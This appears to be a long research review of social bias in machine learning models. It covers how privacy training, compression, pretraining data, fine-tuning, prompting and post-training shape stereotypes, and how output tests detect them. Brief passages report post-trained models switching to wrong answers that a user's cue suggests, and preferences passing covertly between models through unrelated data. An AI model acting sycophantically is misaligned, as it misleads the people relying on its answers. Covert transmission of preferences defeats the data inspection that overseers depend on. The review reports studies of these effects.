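Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed why differentially private training lowers accuracy more for small groups. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s had a size of 12, while those for the common digits were below 3. Limiting gradients to a size of 1 would shrink a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its size, but one of 3 only to a third. The limit therefore reduces learning most for the 8s, the digit on which the model most needs to improve. The noise added during training makes this worse, because a batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s.

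With ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With clipping alone, it recognised 93% of 8s. With both clipping and noise, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. The gap between the two digits grew from 2 to 21 percentage points with no change to the data.

In a test of gender classification with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training again reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African American English, which were outnumbered 60 to one. The tweet result is weaker evidence because 90% of the tweets contained emojis that gave away the answer, which the researchers had added to speed up training. Scarcity doesn't fully explain the pattern, since a model trained to classify wildlife photographs did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare.

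Counting the digits or the faces would have identified the group at risk, but it would not have shown whether that group would lose two points or 20. Developers also cannot use some of the usual repairs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight would break the privacy guarantee.

More recently, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime* that privacy causes only a small loss in performance for one class of very large models with enough training data. Their result concerns overall performance, which can stay high while accuracy for a small group falls.

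### Compressing large language models

The most common way to compress a language model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as four instead of 16. Newer tests show that quantization changes bias, but its effect on rare groups follows no simple rule.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues compressed four models of 8 to 14 billion weights in seven ways in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Compression tended to make the models' answers slightly more stereotyped and less fair, but it made their text less toxic. It mostly did not widen gaps between groups, except in some fairness tests.

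Bias tests can give conflicting results for the same compressed model. After its weights were cut to three bits, Llama 3.1 8B gave more stereotyped answers to questions that had no correct answer, raising its bias score from 3.8 to 13.0, where 0 means no bias. But in a test of which sentences it assigned higher probability, its preference for stereotypes fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% means no preference. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 63.1% to 42.6%, so some of the apparent improvement may just be the model becoming less capable.

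Averages can also hide changes to individual answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 compressed models with the 10 originals. In one test of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score had not changed significantly. Responses were far more likely to change where the original model's uncertainty was high. Four-bit compression significantly changed the overall scores in 9% to 13% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 2% for eight-bit compression. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

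The compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B gave 10.3% fewer biased answers about short people, but 7% more about men. Qwen's developer does not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this difference reflects how often each group appeared in it. Across all the models, significant changes increased bias about as often as they reduced it. These results support Hooker's general claim that design affects bias, but not a rule that compression harms the rarest groups.

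A different compression method can sometimes reduce bias. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to a standard compression method without changing the training data. In one model, this reduced bias on five categories of ambiguous questions but increased it on questions about disability and race.

### When stereotypes appear

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed bias through every stage of training by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as it trains. These included models trained with 10 random seeds and on 25 data mixtures.

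They used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and the other changes it, here by replacing "lazy" with "diligent". The model gives each sentence a probability, P, and the team calculates:

sentence score = log P ÷ length in bytes

bias score = pairs in which the stereotype scores higher ÷ all pairs

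Dividing log P by sentence length stops a sentence from scoring higher just because it is short. For example, if the stereotyped sentence is 40 bytes long with a log P of −60, and the other is 44 bytes long with a log P of −63, the first is more probable but the second has the higher log P per byte (−1.43 compared with −1.5). A bias score of 50% means that the stereotyped sentence scores higher in half the pairs. The bias score doesn't measure the size of the difference within each pair, so a tiny change can reverse the result for a pair.

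OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute, acquired most of its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. In a separate early run that saved checkpoints more often, its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 44% after 1,000 steps to 58% after 20,000. The scores then stayed fairly stable for the rest of training. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B, another open model, also acquired bias early.

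The rise came as the models were learning to predict ordinary text. Yahia and colleagues think this is because stereotypes are among the common word patterns a model learns first. Results for different sizes of Qwen3 partly fit this explanation. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, the smallest model scored 0.22 on a test of biased associations, mid-sized ones scored 0.37 to 0.38, and a large one scored 0.34. The study suggests that the smallest model had learned stereotypes less well.

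To test the link with the data, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each pair appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. They measured the association between two words, u and v, with pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

If "Italy" and "lazy" appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 3. If "Italy" and "diligent" appear together twice as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 1. The difference of 2 means that "Italy" is more strongly associated with the stereotypical word in the text.

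Across the pairs, the team compared this difference with the model's preferences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The two were uncorrelated before training, but from step 2,000 onwards they had a positive, statistically significant correlation for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. This is further evidence that data audits are useful, and it covers many kinds of stereotype besides gender. The evidence is still correlational, since nobody changed the counts and retrained the models.

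### Ten models from the same data

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. Ten Pythia models, each with 410 million weights, were trained with different seeds, which changed their starting weights and the order of their training data. The dataset and all other settings were identical, so an audit of the dataset could not have distinguished the models.

Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, a spread of 3.94 points (calculated before rounding). On pairs about physical appearance, the scores ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, a spread of 19.44 points. One model seemed to lean slightly against stereotypes about appearance, and another clearly towards them.

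The 19.44-point spread in appearance scores is a difference of only 14 sentence pairs, because just 72 pairs concern appearance. The gender scores also varied by 14 pairs, but out of 320, so their spread was only 4.38 points. If a model chose between the sentences in each appearance pair by tossing a slightly weighted coin, its score would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, close to the 5.9 observed across the ten models. The models were not choosing at random, but with so few pairs we can't tell whether they would differ as much on other statements about appearance.

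Developers also can't reliably choose a less biased model by comparing seeds. The seed that came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that came closest on StereoSet, and the rankings changed during training. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers who average over seeds are deciding, often without saying so, that these differences do not need explaining. When a company releases one model, its users encounter that model's particular biases.

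### Twenty-five mixtures of data

The team also compared 25 models of about a billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different data recipe. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75%, a wider spread than across the ten seeds. But for physical appearance, the spread across the 25 recipes (15.28 points) was smaller than across the seeds.

Five of the recipes mixed two large text collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions:

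| Share from DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

On StereoSet, the model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline was more biased than the models trained on either collection alone. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effects of mixing data can be uneven, rather than rising or falling steadily as the proportions change. But on CrowS-Pairs, the scores rose with every increase in the share of DCLM-Baseline. Each score in the table has a margin of error of about two points, so the StereoSet pattern may be noise.

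Filtering also gave mixed results. The team compared models trained on all of a collection with models trained on the 10% that a quality filter ranked highest. The filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC, a web collection, but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. StereoSet scores rose in both cases.

Each recipe had only one training run, so random seeds could explain some of these differences. If seeds affect these models as much as they affected the smaller Pythia models, the difference between two runs on the same data would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The fall of 1.85 points could then easily be chance. The rise of 3.70 points is harder to attribute to chance, though the margins of error for the filtered and unfiltered models overlap.

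One filter had a much clearer effect. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00% and the StereoSet score by about two points. The choice of data can therefore matter a good deal. But educational filtering also left FineWeb-Edu with about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share of African American Language, so a filter could lower a stereotype score while removing a group's own writing.

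### Little change after pretraining

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on these sentence preferences. They compared three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training. For stereotypes about gender, race and profession, they measured the average gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities, adjusted for length. Across the nine combinations of model and stereotype type, the change in this gap ranged from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 14.1%. Only three of the changes were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases.

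They also looked for the source of the preference inside each model. First they recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed a pair. Then they added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Finally they put back the original numbers at one point in the model and calculated how much of the lost preference returned:

share restored = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

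For gender in OLMo 2 1B, adding noise lowered the preference from 0.241 to 0.145, and restoring the first-layer activations for that word reversed 70% of the drop. The team then repeated the restoration with activations from the post-trained version of the model, and also put the base model's activations into the post-trained version. In all three model families, these swaps changed the share restored at that point by at most 2.4 percentage points. Post-training apparently changed the model's internal representation of the stereotype very little.

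However, more than half of OLMo's gender preference remained after the noise. The noise may not have removed all the information about gender. The model may also assign higher probabilities to some words than others, whichever group the sentence is about.

Thaler and colleagues saw large changes after post-training in an older OLMo, but they measured how often the model wrote about women. A model can change what it writes in response to a request while ranking pairs of sentences much as before, so their result may be compatible with this finding.

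### Should developers intervene during pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results give good reason to focus on that stage, since the scores rose early and post-training barely changed them. But they did not try to debias a model at any stage. A bias that appears early may still respond to later changes in the data, as one kind of bias did when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched their CLIP models to balanced data near the end of training.

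Developers who want to reduce bias by changing the data also need to know which changes will help. They can learn little about this from the 25 recipes, since the same filter seemed to raise bias in one collection and lower it in another. The results show that a collection's name, or its share of a mixture, is a poor guide to whether bias will rise or fall. However, the team did not count the stereotyped word pairs in each recipe, which weakens this objection to data audits. Those counts might be a better predictor, and someone could test this with the existing models.

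The tests also limit both conclusions. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 21% on the CrowS-Pairs sentences about religion. That score probably comes from the length and spelling of the words, so 50% is not a reliable neutral point for every topic. Critics have found other faults in such sentence pairs. Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. They tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and the comparisons of seeds and recipes used much smaller ones.

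Early emergence suggests a way to choose between datasets. A developer could train on each one for roughly the first 7% of a full run and compare the scores. Telling a real difference from chance would require several seeds per dataset. For a model like OLMo 2 1B, ten such runs on one dataset would take about two-thirds as much compute as one full pretraining run.

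## Whether bias survives fine-tuning, human feedback and prompting

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, training it on people's ratings of its answers, or writing prompts for it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a particular task.

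An audit of pretraining data can at best predict intrinsic bias, the bias of the pretrained model itself. If that bias carries over to systems built on the model, everyone who builds on it can use the same audit to anticipate problems. Otherwise, an employer would learn little from the audit about a CV-screening tool built on the model, and would do better to examine the fine-tuning data.

### Early tests with word embeddings

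In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings correlates with bias in the applications that use them. Word embeddings are an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Many researchers were trying to remove bias from embeddings because they believed this would make applications fairer, but the team knew of no study that had checked.

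They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It resembles the measure Girrbach and colleagues used for CLIP, but uses male and female words instead of pictures of men and women. One version compares career words with family words, and a positive score means the career words are closer to male words than the family words are.

They then used the embeddings in programs for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. To get many data points, they repeatedly made the embeddings more or less biased, retrained the programs, and measured bias in both the embeddings and the programs again. If WEAT were a good guide, a program's bias would rise and fall with the WEAT score of its embeddings.

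For English coreference, word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation, while fastText embeddings showed no significant correlation. For hate speech, most conditions showed no correlation, and a few showed a negative one.

The two types of embedding also produced opposite biases from the same English tweets, so counting the tweets could not have predicted both results. Before any changes, the fastText detector's precision (the share of tweets it flagged that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec detector's precision was 4 points lower.

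Some of the missing correlation came from comparing different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, pointed out that one WEAT test measures how gender is associated with maths and the arts, while the coreference task measures how it is associated with jobs such as doctor and secretary. When they used matching words for both measurements, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others.

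The choice of test sentences can have just as large an effect. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure of bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers used the same dataset to measure both. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, r² was 0.025, so intrinsic bias explained almost none of the variation in the application's bias.

### Changing a model before fine-tuning it

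Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by altering a pretrained model and checking whether the finished application changed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in missing words, for two tasks: identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and recognising toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

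For the biographies, they measured intrinsic bias by how strongly RoBERTa preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". They measured the classifier's bias as a ratio:

bias ratio for an occupation = % of "she" biographies classified correctly ÷ % of "he" biographies classified correctly

For the comments, the intrinsic measure was how negative RoBERTa's completions were for sentences about people from 50 groups. The application measure was how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned each group.

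Before fine-tuning, the team removed bias from RoBERTa's word representations, added random noise to them, or replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes greatly altered RoBERTa's intrinsic bias but mostly left the classifiers' bias unchanged. However strongly the team debiased RoBERTa, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even with no pretraining, the classifier's biases across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary version.

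The fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than RoBERTa's intrinsic bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the bias ratio. A reduction in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Intrinsic bias had a more noticeable effect on the classification of toxic comments. Wrongly flagged comments rose by 3.7% when RoBERTa's words about a group became one standard deviation more negative, and by 6.3% when the toxic share of mentions of that group rose by 10%.

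Pretraining still mattered, as the team found when they tried to clean the fine-tuning data. They removed every comment that mentioned one of the 50 groups, then trained classifiers with and without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between each classifier's biases and those of the ordinary classifier:

| Starting model | Group mentions kept | All group mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
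| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the team removed both the pretraining and the mentions. Debiasing RoBERTa probably achieved so little because both sets of text contained many of the same associations, so either could produce much of the same bias on its own. The comparison is imperfect because the toxicity classifier without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one.

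An audit of only the pretraining data would have missed a large source of bias in the fine-tuning comments. The cleaned comments didn't mention gay people, so an auditor who checked only those might have wrongly concluded that the classifier would learn nothing about them. Steed and colleagues report that their model classed the one-word text "gay" as toxic.

Another experiment with RoBERTa had more success with reducing bias before further fine-tuning. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, split a hate speech dataset in half. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the first half while penalising it for relying on the names of groups, such as "Muslim", and then on the second half without the penalty. The resulting model wrongly flagged 18.6% of 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 24.7%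 when neither stage had the penalty. On posts like those in the training data, however, the gap in false alarms between groups fell only from 37.4 to 34.3.

Jin and colleagues also found benefits when the second stage used a different dataset or task, though the results were less stable when they tried to reduce several biases at once. Their first stage trained the model to do a task in a less biased way, while Steed and colleagues edited a model's word representations before it had learned any task. A correction may last longer if the model learns it as part of a task.

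### The same model with a prompt

Prompting adapts a model without changing its weights, so no fine-tuning data overwrites what it has learned. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the fine-tuning results had encouraged a dangerous assumption that bias in pretrained models does not matter for applications. They tested Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3 on 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. In half the sentences the pronoun could refer to either person, and in the other half only one reading made sense.

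They used the same measure of bias with and without a prompt. For each occupation:

selection bias = % of "he" sentences where the model picks that occupation − % of "she" sentences where it does

If a model picks "mechanic" in 70% of the "he" sentences and 40% of the "she" sentences, the selection bias for mechanics is 30 percentage points towards men. The overall score averages the size of the bias across 40 occupations, ignoring its direction, so a bias towards men in one job cannot cancel out a bias towards women in another.

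In the intrinsic test, the model continued a text with one of the occupations. In the prompted test, it answered a multiple-choice question that also offered "Unknown", with either zero or three examples in the prompt. The selection biases from the two tests correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

The amount of bias can still fall. Llama 3 70B's overall score dropped from 21.96% in the intrinsic test to 9.88% with a prompt and no examples, while the correlation was 0.94. Correlation measures whether the same occupations lean the same way and keep their relative positions, so it can stay high when every bias shrinks. If a model's biases for three occupations were +40, +10 and −30 points, halving them to +20, +5 and −15 would give a correlation of 1. Someone using the prompted 70B model would see less than half as much bias, but in much the same occupations.

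The other models improved less. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 36.87% to 27.79%, and Falcon's fell only from 29.46% to 28.23%. The published results for Mistral with no examples are identical to Llama 3 8B's in every column, which looks like a copying error. The team tested other kinds of bias with questions about people. The lowest correlation in any model was 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.98 for age, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

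Telling a model to be fair reduced its bias only slightly. In an earlier version of *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality, and its bias score fell from 27.79% to 25.83%. When they told it to embrace misogyny, the score rose to 32.79%. Across all four models, the correlation between bias after prompting and intrinsic bias stayed at 0.92 or above whichever instruction they gave.

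Sivakumar and colleagues had more success with prompts that stated the opposite of a stereotype, such as that most drummers are women. One such prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 9.33% and reversed the pattern, with a correlation of −0.47. But a similar prompt left Falcon's correlation at 0.87, so developers cannot assume a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

These correlations have two weaknesses as evidence of transfer from pretraining. Both tests used the same sentences, and *Choose Your Lenses* found that a strong correlation under that condition could depend on the dataset. The main results also come from models that had already been post-trained. The team checked the effect of this for Mistral and Falcon by comparing each model before and after instruction tuning. Intrinsic biases in the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, though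 Mistral's overall score fell from 40.87% to 34.06%.

### From associations to decisions

A more recent study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), used very different tasks for its two measurements and found little sign of transfer. It asked eight models how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, using records that were identical except for the applicants' names.

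Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more strongly than common surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher out of 100 than common ones. Yet its decisions barely favoured them, and in five of the models any effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the models, the strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with the bias in decisions, but an estimate from eight models is too imprecise to rule out a real relationship.

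The applicant results may differ from the pronoun results because the applicants' records contained relevant evidence, such as qualifications, while half of the pronoun sentences gave no basis for choosing either occupation. With a prompt, Llama 3 8B had an overall selection bias of 48.69% on those sentences but only 7.30% on the ones with a clear answer. An association from pretraining may therefore have its largest effect when the input does not determine the answer.

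### Why the studies disagree

The studies of fine-tuning and prompting differ in at least three ways. RoBERTa fills in missing words and has at most about 355 million weights, while Llama, Falcon and Mistral predict the next word and have 7 to 70 billion. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using data with its own biases, but prompting leaves them unchanged. Earlier researchers also used different measures for intrinsic bias and application bias, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues used one for both. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributes.

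Correlation also does not establish cause, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RoBERTa's intrinsic bias correlated with the bias of the occupation classifier (0.43) and the toxicity classifier (0.59), but changing the intrinsic bias barely changed the occupation classifier. The biases were correlated largely because similar stereotypes appeared in the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Prompting adds no further training data, so the model's weights are a more plausible cause, but those weights reflect post-training as well as pretraining.

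Swapping the fine-tuning data between models can help separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. Fine-tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions in OLMo 7B and T5 11B. On one test of whether beliefs distort logical reasoning, OLMo's score had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds.

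Itzhak and colleagues found that models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the pretrained models, OLMo and T5, also differ in size and design, so their pretraining data may not be the reason. Only a few of the 32 biases they studied are social. Their conclusion is consistent with that of Yahia and colleagues, who found across 780 checkpoints that stereotypes formed early in pretraining and changed little later.

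An audit of pretraining data is therefore likely to be more useful to someone who prompts a general-purpose model than to someone who fine-tunes a small classifier. In both cases, it would miss anything that post-training adds.

### Biases that post-training adds

Some biases are nearly absent until post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

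The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped about 5,950 times, and the base version flipped 11 times. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo flipped 1% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. These are counts, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly had fewer chances to flip, but this probably doesn't explain such large differences.

Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 flips before post-training and about 3,680 after. Its developer had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have introduced the behavior during pretraining, but they could not test this. In four of the five families, testing the base model would have given almost no warning that the post-trained model would follow cues, although following a cue is not a social bias.

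Post-training can also change how models treat groups of people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models as recruiters. Each model read a job advertisement and two profiles, then chose whom to interview. The researchers varied the name on one profile to suggest race and gender, and the graduation date to suggest an age of 22–35 or 45–58. They ran 121,600 trials per model version across 76 occupations.

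The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the base versions to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. OLMo 3's developer releases versions from between the training stages, and these show that the age bias grew during fine-tuning on example answers. The model also improved most at matching applicants to jobs during this stage.

The models' decisions also agreed more after post-training. Systemic exclusion, in which one employer's model after another rejects the same person, rose from 5.6% to 17.3% of applicants. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, and Bone and colleagues attribute this inequality mainly to age bias. Post-training may have revealed some of this bias instead of creating it. A base model that is poor at choosing between applicants will choose more randomly, which would hide a preference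 it had already learned.

To see how post-training data shape a model's opinions, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data directly. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on sets of answers in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, and calculated:

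agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats and the model later sided with Democrats 90% of the time, it amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points. All three models amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. The pattern remained when the team used the probabilities of all the answers, so recording only each model's most likely answer does not fully explain it. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

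The training method mattered more than the choice of model. Every model first learned from example answers. Some then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, from rewards for their own answers, or from both. Amplification was weakest when the pairs came before the rewards and much stronger in the reverse order, though a count of the opinions in the data would have been the same in both cases.

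The methods also differed in how well they corrected an existing preference. Further training on a balanced set of example answers brought Llama 3.1 8B close to even between the two parties, whatever its starting point. Training on balanced pairs changed its preference little, and a strong preference for one party went away only when most of the new answers came from the other.

### What human feedback leaves in place

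Human feedback often reaches a model through a reward model, which is itself built from a pretrained model and learns to score answers as people would. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values, and traced the differences to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when new reward models were trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. A developer could therefore audit every human rating and still miss a bias in the reward model's scores.

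Feedback can also remove the obvious signs of bias and leave subtler ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models trained to follow human values appeared unbiased when tested directly, but showed more racial stereotyping in word association tests than models without that training. When the context was ambiguous, the trained models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues think this kept the models' safeguards from taking effect. They reduced the bias by making those layers represent race more strongly.

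*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used prompts that described people by demographic group and occupation. Instruction tuning made the models' answers more expert overall, but mostly left the groups in the same order. It also widened the gaps in the answers' reading level between people of different ages and levels of education. Some of this widening may be reasonable, since a child and a doctor often need different explanations.

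### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

All the audits so far assume that people can find a bias in the data by looking for the right words or pictures. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions) telling it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests and fine-tune a "student" model on them. Then they ask the student about animals to see whether it now prefers cats too.

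In a common version of the experiment, the teacher's answers are lists of numbers. A search for "cat" would find nothing, and according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), people cannot see the relevant patterns by inspecting the data. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start as the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry information only a closely related model can pick up. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites newer work in which preferences passed between different models when the requests covered many subjects.

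The effect also occurs in models that handle images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model with a visual preference supplied numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student that started as the same model picked up part of the preference. In an experiment with pandas, the researchers removed animal names from the models' answers and compared the wording. The student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 of 334 examples, a control student's was closer in 71, and 95 were ties.

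These experiments are mainly evidence about the limits of inspecting data, since a liking for pandas is not a social bias. Two results are closer to social bias. The image study also found that preferences about facial attributes could pass to a student model. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained to favour one group's opinions passed this bias on to smaller models, including some from other families, through task data with no explicit opinion questions. Those data may have contained subtler hints of opinion, so the mechanism may differ from that in the number-list experiments.

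Testing a model trained on another model's output can reveal biases that a search of its training data misses. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites research that detected a hidden preference by comparing a model's internal activations before and after training. Developers could also record which model generated the data and test that model for bias before using the data.

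## What tests of model outputs reveal and miss

Researchers can test a finished model for social bias without access to its training data, which most companies keep secret. They give the model chosen inputs, record the answers or pictures it produces, and compare the results for different groups.

### Four kinds of test

Tests with paired sentences, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, require the model's probabilities for the words in each sentence, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, changed their method for some tests of GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access to these probabilities. The other three kinds of test can use a model's ordinary answers or pictures, so anyone with an account can run them.

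Question sets such as BBQ describe a short scene with two people from different groups. For example, an old man and a young man apply for the same job, and the question is which of them is bad with computers. The text does not say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds the missing fact, to check whether the model still follows the stereotype when the text contradicts it. For the unanswerable questions:

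bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers that reverse the stereotype) ÷ all questions

If a model gets 80 of 100 such questions right, follows the stereotype 15 times and reverses it five times, its score is 10%.

Substitution tests change one detail of an input, such as a name or a group, and leave everything else the same. If the answers differ consistently, the changed detail must be the reason.

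To test an image generator, a researcher sends it the same neutral prompt, such as "a person", hundreds of times, because the same prompt can produce quite different pictures. The researcher then labels the people in the pictures by gender, race or skin tone and compares each group's share with a target.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues used substitution to look for prejudice against African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The team put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective they compared the two dialects:

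association = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) ÷ P(adjective | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the original tweet and 1% after the translation, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates "lazy" with the dialect of the original tweet. The text never mentions race. Because real job applicants do not write translations of each other's posts, the team also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and found similar results.

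One study tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to see which adjectives they associated with African American English. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had also put these three among their top five for Black people in surveys published in 1933 and 1951. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not adequately explain the results.

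The team then asked the models to match the writers to 84 occupations. The jobs most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while those least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death for first-degree murder, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

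The gaps show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. But the models had only a tweet to go on, and any real court would have more. As with the ambiguous pronoun sentences, the gaps might be smaller if the models had real evidence to consider.

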